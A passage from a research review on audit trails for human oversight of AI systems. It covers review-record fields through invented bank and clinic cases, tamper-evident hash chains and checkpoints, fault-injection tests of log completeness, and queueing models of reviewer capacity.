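A reviewer's name does not establish that the person was entitled to decide. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a plain log shows that somebody used an authority, but not whether it covered this kind of decision or had already been withdrawn. FINRA's rules deal with this by making firms keep dated lists of their supervisors. Janssen adds that to conclude that a person could have intervened, an investigator must know when the output reached the reviewer and when it took effect. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents, treats an absent reviewer as a failure that the organisation must plan for. The record should therefore include the cases where nobody answered, and what the system did instead.

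*GAZE* (2025), a system for labelling video, records the decision by saving the state of each item before and after the reviewer's action, along with a code for the reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a reason when the reviewer agrees as well as when they disagree, as Colorado's draft rules would. This adds work to every approval, and someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day will probably paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for a reason for approvals makes more sense where they are few and the stakes are high.

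An approval record also does not prove that the approved action took place. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format with separate records for the decision, the resulting instruction, the action the system carried out and the observed effect, so that an investigator can compare what a person authorised with what the system did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed anything. It recommends tracing a proposed action through the whole system to check whether a rejection blocks it and whether a change made after approval triggers a new request, a test that its author's own approval queue failed.

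*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats six fields as mandatory: a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. Article 12 of the Act does not list these fields for most systems. An organisation could record all six and still have no record of what the operator decided.

### The audit-trail framework of Ojewale and colleagues

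The fields above describe a single intervention. Ojewale and colleagues also want to record everything that led up to it. Their trail starts with the data and training behind the base model, then covers an organisation's choice of that model, its adaptation and testing, its deployment, and its everyday use, including complaints and repairs. A bank choosing a base model, for example, would record the exact release, the licence terms, the intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for the project.

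Ordinary engineering logs already contain much of the technical part of the record. The framework adds records of three types of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within stated limits. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

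Suppose the bank wanted to launch BankGPT before it had finished testing for bias. A waiver would record who allowed this, for which version, for how long and why. After the complaint, investigators could check whether the assistant had kept running after the waiver expired.

The architecture has three parts:

- Capture: small pieces of software report events from training, deployment and everyday use, and people enter their decisions through a separate tool.
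- Store: the events go into one log that only accepts additions, with a hash chain (a sequence of linked digital fingerprints) to reveal later changes.
- Use: auditors check that the log is intact, filter it by model or deployment, compare versions and export evidence.

All events share a few core fields, and a sector can add its own. For example, a profile for high-risk systems could require an approval before every deployment.

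Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. It connects to a widely used training tool with a few lines of code, records requests to a running model, and has a command-line tool for approvals, waivers and attestations. This shows that engineers can put technical events and human decisions into the same log without rebuilding their systems.

Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate little about whether the log helps anyone. They ran no user study or field trial, applied the framework only on paper to two cases they invented, and describe the extra work as modest without measuring it. No auditor has used the log to investigate an incident, let alone been compared with a control group working without it. Janssen has planned a roughly similar experiment, in which three panels of experts would try to settle the same factual questions using progressively richer records, but had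 no results to report in July 2026.

The Python version also has a gap in everyday supervision, because its ready-made entry types for human decisions mostly cover whole models, datasets and releases. A doctor's correction of one sentence needs a new entry type, which an engineer could add with the library's general logging function. By default, the software keeps fingerprints of requests and answers rather than their full text. Investigators can use a fingerprint to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but if nobody saved BankGPT's advice, they could not recover it.

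### A clinician edits a follow-up plan

In the second invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care doctors. Months after its launch, the patient safety office notices that patients with abnormal results have waited too long for follow-up.

One such patient might have a small lump in the lung. The radiologist recommends another scan in three months, NoteAssist drafts a plan for a scan in 12 months, and the doctor corrects it. Assume also, going beyond the original case, that the hospital has connected NoteAssist to its booking system. A full record of the doctor's intervention could look like this:

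| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | NoteAssist 2.3, prompt template 17, settings file 9 |
| Input and retrieved material | Notes from the visit; radiologist's report of 2 June |
| Model's output | "Repeat chest scan in 12 months" |
| Shown to the reviewer | The draft and a one-line summary of the report; doctor opened the full report at 14:06 |
| Reviewer and authority | Dr Moreno, the patient's doctor, authorised to edit and sign plans since January |
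| Time of review | Draft appeared at 14:05:00; doctor signed at 14:07:30 |
| Decision and edit | Edited: "12 months" changed to "3 months" |
| Reason | Radiologist recommends three months |
| What took effect | Corrected plan filed; scan booked at 14:04 for 12 months' time, booking never updated |

The patient has the scan a year later, and by then the lump has grown. With the whole record, an investigator can quickly establish that Moreno caught the error, but that the booking system had copied the date from the draft before it reached the doctor's screen. Take away any one field and a different question becomes unanswerable:

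- Without the versions, the hospital cannot find the other patients whose plans came from template 17.
- Without the input, it cannot tell whether the model ignored the radiologist's advice or never received it.
- Without the model's output, it cannot tell what the draft recommended before Moreno changed it.
- Without the material shown, it cannot tell whether Moreno needed to open the full report to notice the error.
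- Without the reviewer and their authority, it does not know whom to interview or whether that person was allowed to change the plan.
- Without the time of review, it cannot tell whether the booking came before or after Moreno could have stopped it.
- Without the decision and edit, it cannot tell whether Moreno corrected the plan or signed it as drafted.
- Without the reason, it cannot tell whether the model had made a mistake or the patient had asked for an earlier scan.
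- Without what took effect, it cannot explain why the patient waited a year when the plan called for three months.

An investigator who had every entry except the last would probably conclude that oversight had worked. The last entry should come from the booking system rather than NoteAssist, which may be able to confirm only that it sent a date. Abak proposes that the record state whether the system reporting an effect also carried out the action. A report with a valid digital signature can still be false, because the signature shows only who made the report and that nobody has changed it since.

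Keeping the whole history also takes care. The software Akhtar and Freeman use to illustrate their design overwrites a reviewer's first edit when the reviewer makes a second. If Moreno had changed the plan to six months and then to three, the six-month version would be lost.

### What a logged click can prove

If Moreno had simply approved the draft, the logged click would not show that anyone had read the plan. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that organisations should check correction rates, reasons and review times, and also read individual cases.

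A short review time can show that a reviewer did not read the whole output, but a long one does not prove careful reading. A 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a doctor who signs it four seconds after first seeing it has not read it all. A doctor who signs after ten minutes may have studied every line or spent the time on something else.

An edit is stronger evidence, but only about the passage that changed. Moreno evidently thought about the date of the scan, but the edit does not show whether Moreno noticed that the draft also left out a blood test. Some edits are matters of taste, such as replacing "commence" with "start", and a log that only counts changes will not distinguish them from corrections of dangerous errors.

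Override rates can be informative when the hospital compares reviewers who do the same work. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns 500 drafts to each of two doctors, and one changes 10 while the other changes 100. Both should have received a similar number of bad drafts, so the first doctor is missing errors, the second is rewriting acceptable text, or both. The hospital can't tell which from the rates alone. It also has little past experience to draw on, because Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure override rates in deployed systems.

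*GAZE* sends a fixed fraction of accepted items for blind re-review, in which another person judges the item without seeing the first verdict. If second readers found errors in 8 of 100 drafts that a doctor had accepted, the hospital would have good reason to worry about that doctor's reviews, or about how many drafts it was asking the doctor to sign.

The hospital could also collect better evidence at the time of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. If Moreno had entered "3 months", then seen the draft and switched to "12 months", the record would show the model's influence directly. However, the doctor would first have to work out the plan unaided, and hospitals buy assistants partly to avoid that work. The method suits a sample of cases, or a few especially dangerous decisions,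 better than every note.

### Evidence split between organisations

The hospital probably could not fill in the first row of Moreno's record alone, because the vendor of NoteAssist may control the prompt template and settings, and another company may have trained the base model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research on the "accountability horizon", meaning that organisations can see little of the supply chain beyond the companies they contract with.

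According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers may keep a risk to themselves for commercial reasons or may not know that they have created it. Some risks arise only when several companies' components work together. Disclosure can overcome commercial secrecy, but it cannot reveal a fault that no supplier knows about. Somebody would have to compare NoteAssist's records with the booking system's to find the booking error.

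Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations exchange signed pointers to their records. A vendor would keep its detailed records private but give a hospital a signed pointer to each relevant entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and file fingerprints. If the vendor later produces the full entry, the hospital can check that it is the original.

But a pointer does not oblige the vendor to produce anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that an organisation has no authority over the provider of its base model. It can choose a different model, negotiate contract terms or rely on whatever duties the law places on the provider. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should negotiate then for the exact versions with every draft, notice of any change, and access to the vendor's detailed records after a serious incident.

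### Patient data and the GDPR

A full record of Moreno's edit contains a patient's identity, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. If the hospital copies it into an audit log, engineers and auditors may see details they otherwise could not. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and preferring facts about an event to its full text. The main log would hold fingerprints or redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open.

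In this case, the main log could hold the versions, the times, the type of decision and a reference to the patient's file, where the hospital would keep both the draft and the correction. This fails if the file contains only the final plan. A fingerprint of a very short text can also reveal the text. Anyone who knows that an entry is a follow-up interval can compute the fingerprints of "3 months", "6 months" and "12 months" and see which one matches, unless the hospital adds a secret value to the text before computing its fingerprint.

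The GDPR allows organisations to keep data about identifiable people only for as long as their purposes require, and it gives no number of years. Akhtar and Freeman want a history that people can add to but not delete from. This protects the evidence against a cover-up, but it makes the history unsuitable for personal data that the hospital must eventually erase.

Storing the text separately from the permanent log also helps here. The hospital could delete drafts and edits after a set period, pausing deletion for any patient with an open complaint, and keep the versions and decision types for longer without anything that identifies the patient. It would eventually need to remove or replace doctors' names too, since the GDPR also protects staff. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include the retention policy, which would help an investigator tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious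 gap.

Deleting drafts makes late complaints harder to investigate. If the hospital deletes drafts after three years and a patient complains in the fourth, an investigator may learn that template 17 was in use but not what it produced for that patient. The hospital can justify keeping drafts longer if patients can still bring legal claims, but it has to decide this in advance and write down why.

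### Monitoring the reviewers

The times and edits that help explain Moreno's case also show how fast Moreno works, so a manager could use the log to rank doctors by notes signed per hour. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be legitimate, proportionate and auditable. To make access auditable, the system would record each time a manager looked up an individual doctor.

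Careless monitoring is unfair to staff and can ruin the evidence. Doctors who know that the hospital penalises quick approvals can leave a draft open while they do something else. Doctors who know that it expects a certain rate of corrections can change a few harmless words. Both tactics would improve the numbers without improving the reviews.

The hospital could sensibly use team averages for routine management and open individual records only for a stated reason, such as a patient's complaint. But averages can hide a doctor who signs everything unread, so the hospital would also need to treat a bad result in blind re-review as a reason to open that doctor's records, and tell staff so beforehand.

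## How well logging systems keep records intact and complete

A record of Dr Moreno's correction helps an investigator only if the hospital saved it and nobody has secretly changed it since. Tamper evidence means that people can detect any change to a stored record. Completeness means that the log contains every event it should, which is harder to achieve than tamper evidence and much harder to prove. Engineers have had tamper-evidence methods that add little overhead for decades, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made their records tamper-evident.

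### How a hash chain exposes an altered record

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives the same hash for the same text and a completely different hash if a single character changes. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous hash:

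h_i = SHA-256(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The software has to write every record in one standard format, because even an extra space would change the hash.

Suppose the hospital stores Moreno's case as three records (the shortened hashes are invented):

| Record | Contents | Stored hash |
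|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:00, draft appears: "Repeat chest scan in 12 months" | 5e21 |
| 2 | 14:07:30, Dr Moreno changes "12 months" to "3 months" | 9c4f |
| 3 | 14:07:31, corrected plan filed | 27ab |

Later, someone who wants to blame the doctor rewrites record 2 as "Dr Moreno approves the draft". An auditor joins 5e21 to the new text, computes the hash and gets d170. The stored hash is 9c4f, so the auditor knows something has changed. If that person also replaces 9c4f with d170, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails, because its stored hash, 27ab, was computed from 9c4f joined to record 3.

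The culprit can get around this by also recomputing record 3 and every record after it. A computer can do that quickly, and the forged chain then passes every check, but its final hash is no longer 27ab. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different histories can end in the same hash only if somebody has found two different inputs that produce the same hash. Anyone outside the hospital who wrote down 27ab on the day can therefore expose the forgery. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that lets its operators copy the latest hash to outside storage for this reason. According to the paper, nothing else would reveal a complete rewrite by someone with privileged access.

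Operators can delete patients' data on schedule without breaking the hash chain if the hashes cover a fingerprint of each text rather than the encrypted text itself, as in *aiAuthZ*.

### Merkle trees, checkpoints and timestamps

An auditor checking one record against the final hash of a chain has to work through every later record. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With four records, it hashes together the hashes of records 1 and 2, does the same for records 3 and 4, and combines the two results into the root.

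To prove that record 2 is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor record 2, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor can rebuild the root from these without seeing any other patient's record. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. Zhang (2026) measured a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries in *Right to History*, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A similar short proof can show that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged.

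A checkpoint is the root of a hash tree, or the latest hash in a chain, that the operator signs at regular intervals. It is most useful when an outsider, such as an auditor or regulator, keeps a copy. The outsider also has to get the key for checking signatures directly from a trusted source, because a forger could otherwise sign a false log and attach a matching key.

A trusted timestamp adds a date that the operator cannot choose. The hospital sends the root to an independent timestamp authority, which signs it together with the current time. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, an outside commitment like this can show that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The hospital could not invent an approval in December, after a complaint, and get a June timestamp for it, but it could have timestamped a false record in June.

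In the EU, timestamps from an officially qualified provider also carry a legal presumption of integrity. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes using them for logs of AI agents' actions. The system was still being built, so the paper reports no test results. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before the next checkpoint covers them.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each layer adds by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, where no later event could reveal the change. Merkle roots saved for every 100 events exposed them at all ten. Neither method detected when the operator kept two internally consistent but conflicting versions of the log to show to different people. Publishing the roots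 outside the operator's control exposed this in all ten attempts.

| What happened to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with checkpoints held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited, deleted or moved an older record | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone removed the newest records | Not exposed | Exposed if a checkpoint covered them |
| Someone edited a record and recomputed the chain | Not exposed | Exposed if a checkpoint covered the record |
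| The operator kept two versions | Not exposed | Exposed when someone compares them with the checkpoints |
| Someone backdated a record | Not exposed | Exposed if the checkpoints carry trusted timestamps |
| The system never recorded the event | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The interval between checkpoints determines how many records an operator can alter unnoticed. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves less than two minutes of records exposed, while one every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. They think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A hospital that answers to a known regulator could use a timestamp authority instead.

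### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

If a crash destroys records 2 and 3 of Moreno's case, record 1 still matches its hash, so the chain passes verification and an auditor sees a draft that appears unreviewed. An outside checkpoint would reveal the loss if the hospital had sent one after 14:07:31, but crashes tend to destroy the newest records, which are the least likely to be covered by a checkpoint.

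Checkpoints don't help if the system never wrote the record, because no field in a log can reveal an event that is missing from it (Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). An auditor has to compare the log with a record that the audited system does not write. Zhao's example is an agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own list of deliveries, so the auditor can look for emails that appear in only one of the two records. A hospital could do the same with its patient records. If doctors filed 412 follow-up plans on Monday and the review log has 409 entries, three reviews are missing from the log or never took place. This method misses anything that bypassed both systems.

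PayPal engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) report such losses in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. Their gateway, which connects more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of applications to language models, originally held usage records in a queue in memory before sending them on. It lost records without warning when the queue filled up, repeated attempts to send them failed, a server shut down, or a user disconnected early. PayPal replaced the queue with a log that the gateway writes for every request, including interrupted ones. A crash can still destroy the last few seconds of records, but the engineers now know roughly how much they can lose.

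### A test of saving the record before answering

A system can prevent much of this loss by withholding its answer until it has saved the record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether this works when parts of the system fail, using a service from a product called Oathpost. When an AI agent requests an action, such as issuing a refund, the service checks the organisation's rules and then allows the action, refuses it or requires a person's approval. It saves each decision to a hash chain in a database before it replies, and returns an error if it cannot save the decision.

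Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashing and freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network, filling the disk, and killing the service itself. Shaw tested each fault five times and also did five control runs without faults, for a total of 70 runs of 75 seconds each. The test program sent about 30 requests a second and kept its own list of the answers it received. After each run, Shaw compared that list with the chain.

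Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Every decision the program received was in the chain exactly once, and the program had requested every decision in the chain. All 70 chains passed verification.

To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw crashed the database in five more runs with a weaker setting, under which the database reports a record as saved slightly before it reaches the disk. The system lost its records of seven decisions that it had already sent to the program, at least one in each run, yet every chain still verified. In Shaw's example, an agent has paid a customer $450 and no record remains of who or what authorised the payment.

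Arslan (2026) found a similar problem with backup copies in *Janus*, a system that records agents' decisions before they take effect. The log's integrity survived 81,033 rounds of killing and restarting the program that writes it. But when Arslan killed the main copy during a series of writes and switched to the backup, the system lost one of 40 records it had already confirmed, and the remaining log still passed verification.

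Shaw found no missing decisions, which is good evidence that the design works, but losses may be more common than 125,112 successes suggest. Losses are most likely in the fraction of a second around each failure, and most faults occurred only five times. A fault that caused a loss one time in three would still produce five runs without a loss about 13% of the time.

Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, with one fault at a time, and built both the service and the program that checked it. The tests did not include power cuts or a dishonest operator. They also covered only one design, so they do not show how a bank's existing logging system would behave.

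### What a saved decision leaves out

Saving first also produces the opposite error, a record of a decision that nobody received in time. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the chain contained a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which Oathpost's client software would have given up. If the client refuses to act without an answer, the chain contains permission for something that never happened. This is usually safer than an unrecorded action, but an auditor who treats every "allow" as a completed action will overcount the actions taken.

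Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the client software, under three of the faults and in a control, and logged whether each action ran. Under the strict setting, no action ran without recorded permission. Because that extra log was part of the experiment, a hospital would still need its booking system's own record to check which actions ran.

The tests are even further from measuring human oversight. The service can ask for a person's approval, but none of the test requests led to one, so Shaw did not test whether the system preserves approvals during a failure. Even if it does, a preserved approval would not show that the person reviewed the request carefully.

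### Stopping work or continuing with a marked gap

When logging fails, an organisation must either stop the work or let it continue without a full record. Oathpost supports both. Under the strict setting, the client software blocks the action. Under the permissive setting, the client first saves a note locally, called a gap marker, that the action is about to run without a decision from the service. It then lets the action run and delivers the gap marker later.

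When Shaw crashed the database in the client test, the strict setting blocked 199 of 2,183 calls. Under the permissive setting, all 1,888 calls ran, 62 of them with a gap marker. When the service's memory cache failed instead, 65 calls received both a gap marker and an ordinary record, because the client stopped waiting and the service recorded its decision afterwards. An auditor who adds up the two kinds of record will count those calls twice.

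The right choice depends on whether delay or a missing record would do more harm. Suppose a hospital's log fails for 20 minutes, and NoteAssist now books scans by itself, drafts visit summaries and alerts emergency doctors to dangerous blood results. The hospital should hold the bookings, because a 20-minute wait doesn't harm a patient due for a scan in three months, while an unrecorded booking error might go unnoticed for a year. It should let the alerts through with a gap marker, because a patient with a dangerously high potassium level may not survive the delay. The choice is harder for summaries. Doctors can write them by hand, but in a crowded clinic that takes time away from patients, so the hospital might allow drafts with a marker and have someone check them once the log is working again.

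If a doctor intervenes to correct a dangerous dose or stop the model, the system must comply even if it cannot log the intervention, and the doctor can write down what happened afterwards. A rule that blocks every unrecorded action would also block these interventions unless its designers made an exception.

Gaps also create a temptation to break the log, because anyone who does so can act without a full record. The hospital can reduce this risk by alerting a manager as soon as the first marker appears and by limiting how long unrecorded work may continue. It also has to protect the markers, which are stored on local computers until the log is working again. Shaw did not test what happens to the markers if one of those computers crashes.

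PayPal decides separately for each function whether a failure should block requests. Its gateway rejects requests when it cannot check access rights or carry out a required data protection check, but it keeps handling traffic when performance monitoring fails. By default, Oathpost continues with a gap marker, so a hospital that never looks at the setting will get that behaviour even for automatic bookings.

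### What saving first costs

In Shaw's tests, the service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation while returning 99% of answers within half a second. This rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions. When the service was lightly loaded, writing the record took about 45% of the time it spent on each decision.

The limit applies to each customer's chain separately. Each record needs the hash of the one before it, so the software can add only one record at a time to a chain. Four customers with separate chains completed about three times as many decisions in total as one customer. Distance from the database also matters. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, only about 12% of the requests sent during the fault received a decision.

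In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how much waiting for records to be saved slows a program that writes to a file on the same computer. In buffered mode, one of the three tested, the program hands each record to the operating system, which writes it to disk later. In the other two modes, the program waits until the computer reports that the record is saved.

| Mode | Records per second | Median wait |
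|---|---|---|
| Buffered | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Each record saved before answering | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Saving each record individually was about 112 times slower. Adding more parallel workers did not help, because they had to wait their turn to write to the same log. With every decision, Beshane's program also issues a signed receipt that states whether the record was already saved. A client with a receipt marked "saved" can later challenge the operator to produce the record. A dishonest operator can still hide decisions if nobody kept their receipts.

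Shaw found almost no such difference. With the weaker setting that lost seven decisions, one customer could get 59.6 decisions a second instead of 58.5. Shaw estimates that each record occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk took only 2.5 of those, messages to and from the database took perhaps 4.5, and the measurements do not fully explain the rest. Beshane's program exchanges no messages with a database, so the disk accounts for most of its wait. An organisation should measure its own system before it gives up safe storage for speed, because in a design like Shaw's it would gain almost no speed.

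A logging system can also save several records to disk in one operation, with each decision still waiting until its record is saved. Arslan's system reached 195,393 records a second this way, with 256 programs writing at once. That figure may be too high, because the virtual disk in the test could have reported records as saved before they were. In the same setup, waiting for the recorded decision added a median of 5 to 13 milliseconds to a step under light load.

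### Whether logging or people set the limit

At 58.5 decisions a second, one customer's chain could take about 5 million records a day. At the speed of the slowest of Shaw's five repetitions, it could take almost 1.7 million. At 58.5 a second, the chain could record BankGPT's 10,000 daily answers in less than three minutes, but people would need 500 hours to read them. To read 5 million answers a day at that reading pace, the bank would need more than 31,000 reviewers working eight hours each.

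Agents that take many actions per request bring the load closer to the log's capacity, but not close enough to matter for most organisations. If each of BankGPT's 10,000 requests set off 50 recorded actions, the log would still use only a tenth of its daily capacity. Very large systems can exceed that capacity. A single application at PayPal has sent 60,000 requests in a minute, about 17 times what one of Shaw's chains could handle. An operator of that size would have to split the log into many chains or save several records at once.

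Logging systems don't need to risk losing records of human interventions to save time. Ten reviewers who spend three minutes on each answer make 1,600 decisions in an eight-hour day. Even at the slowest rate Shaw measured, the system could save all of them in under a minute and a half. Reviewers will not notice an extra 16 milliseconds after spending three minutes on an answer.

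## Mathematical models of review capacity

Saving a record of a review takes milliseconds, but the review itself takes minutes, so the number of reviewers limits how much a bank can supervise. Reviewing 200 escalated answers at three minutes each takes ten hours. That total does not determine how long each answer waits, because answers arrive at irregular times and some are much harder to check than others. A queue therefore forms even when the team has enough hours in the day. When the bank reviews answers before release, customers have to wait through that queue.

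*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model people who check AI output. Its numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a real workplace.

### How long an output waits for a reviewer

For a single reviewer, the model needs five quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the arrival rate, the average number of outputs that arrive for review each hour.
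- m is the average time that one review takes.
- ρ (rho) is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work uses up. It equals λ × m.
- c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by m². It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.
- W is the average time an output waits before the reviewer starts on it.

The average wait is then:

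W = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × m

The first factor grows as the reviewer gets closer to being busy all the time, and the second grows as review times vary more. The formula holds if outputs arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and utilisation stays below 100%.

Suppose a loan officer takes an average of five minutes to check one of BankGPT's answers, c² is 1, and ten answers arrive each hour. Checking them takes 50 minutes of each hour, so ρ is 50/60, or about 0.83. The first factor is then 5 and the second is 1, so the average wait is 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 minutes.

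| Answers per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from ten answers an hour to 11 more than doubles the wait, from 25 minutes to 55, because the officer then has only five spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog instead of ten. A manager might fill those ten minutes with two more answers an hour, but the queue would then never stop growing.

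Suppose the average review still takes five minutes but c² is 4. This would happen if 25 of every 26 reviews took three minutes and the other took 55 because the officer had to correct the answer and telephone the customer. The second factor rises from 1 to 2.5, so at ten answers an hour the average wait rises from 25 minutes to 62.5. The long reviews take up 55 of every 130 minutes that the officer works, so an answer that arrives while the officer is busy has a 42% chance of arriving during a long review.

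### Several reviewers, and answers that arrive in bursts

Bartolucci and Vivo treat a whole team as one very fast reviewer. Besanson (2026) uses a more realistic formula in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, in which several reviewers share one queue. If ten officers share a queue that receives 100 answers an hour, each is busy 83% of the time, like the single officer above. The average wait is only about a minute and a half, however, because the next answer goes to whoever is free first.

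The bank loses this advantage if it assigns the answers to individual officers at random. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), content moderation companies commonly do this to share the work fairly, which gives each moderator a separate queue. With ten separate queues, each receiving ten answers an hour, the average wait would return to 25 minutes. A shared queue also needs reviewers who can take any case. If only two of the ten officers understand mortgages, only those two can share the queue of mortgage answers.

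Answers often arrive more unevenly than the formula assumes, for example when thousands of customers ask about an interest rate change on the same morning. A standard approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with a measure of this unevenness. If that measure is 3 instead of 1 and ten answers arrive an hour, the average wait for the single officer's review doubles to about 50 minutes.

Besanson argues that oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is ineffective if the expected wait for review is longer than the time before an action becomes harder to undo. The Act does not include this test, but it is a sensible one. In Besanson's example, an AI agent tries to place an order worth at least €50,000, and the system holds the order for up to ten minutes while it waits for a manager.

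An average wait below ten minutes would still leave some answers waiting too long. When six answers arrive each hour, they wait an average of five minutes for the single officer, but about 18% wait longer than ten. Besanson would have the system refuse any action that nobody has reviewed in time. This is safe for a purchase order, which the agent can resubmit, but worse for a loan applicant, whose refusal would probably count as solely automated under the GDPR if no person had considered it.

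The bank partly controls the arrival rate, because its escalation rule determines how many answers join the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) also includes this dependence in its model. Besanson concludes that an organisation must set its escalation rule and staffing together.

### How errors fall as review time rises

A bank can always shorten the queue by having its reviewers read faster, but they will then miss more. Bartolucci and Vivo describe this trade-off with a curve:

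p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here r is the time a person spends on a review, and p(r) is the chance that the output still contains an undetected error afterwards. With no review, that chance is p0. It never falls below p∞, the chance of an error that nobody could find by reading the output, however long the review lasts. The reviewer's skill is κ (kappa), and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

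Suppose 100 of BankGPT's 10,000 daily answers are wrong, ten of those errors are impossible to spot, and κ is 0.5 per minute. The table shows the results at different reading speeds.

| Time per answer | Reviewer hours a day | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 29 seconds | 80 | 81 |
| 3 minutes | 500 | 30 |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 14 |

The first 500 hours of review remove 70 errors, and the next 500 remove only 16 more. At that point the bank would probably do better to have people fix the prompt template.

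Bartolucci and Vivo assume the shape of this curve rather than fitting it to data. It seems reasonable that reviewers find fewer errors in each successive minute, but the curve also implies that they find errors fastest in the first seconds of a review. That is doubtful when the evidence is in another document. If an officer needs two minutes to open and read the lending policy, a 29-second review may catch only typing errors.

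### When faster work makes the queue longer

Some errors that escape review come back as complaints or corrections, and this rework takes up the time of the same people who review new outputs. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (c² is 0.10). With AI assistance, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and later causes an average of two hours and 20 minutes of rework. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the variation increases (c² rises to 1.25).

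| Tasks arriving every ten hours | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The AI saves nine minutes per task however busy the team is. When the team has time to spare, that saving barely shortens the queue, and an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. When the team is nearly overloaded, the saving affects the wait more than the variation in task length does. The wait is the same with and without the AI at about 7.6 tasks every ten hours.

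AI does less harm in this example than the longer waits alone would indicate, because it also shortens the work. At five tasks every ten hours, a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion either way: 33 minutes of waiting and 60 of work by hand, or 42 and 51 with AI. AI never lengthens this total by more than about a minute, whatever the arrival rate. The example therefore shows that rework can cancel out a real saving, but rework would have to be longer or more frequent before AI made customers noticeably worse off.

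To measure its own c², a bank has to link each complaint or correction to the output that caused it, because a log of review times alone would miss the long cases. Those cases are rare and may arrive months later, so a few weeks of data will usually make the AI look better than it is.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Experienced reviewers do not give every draft the same attention. They glance at a draft, judge how likely it is to be wrong, and decide how long to spend on it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best way to do this when every minute of checking also delays the rest of the queue. Their reviewer chooses the review time r that minimises

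θr + Kπe^(−κr)

where π (pi) is the perceived chance that the draft is wrong, K is the loss if an error escapes, and θ (theta) is the cost that an extra hour of review imposes on everyone waiting. The first term is the cost of delay and the second is the expected cost of a missed error. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that enough review would catch any error.

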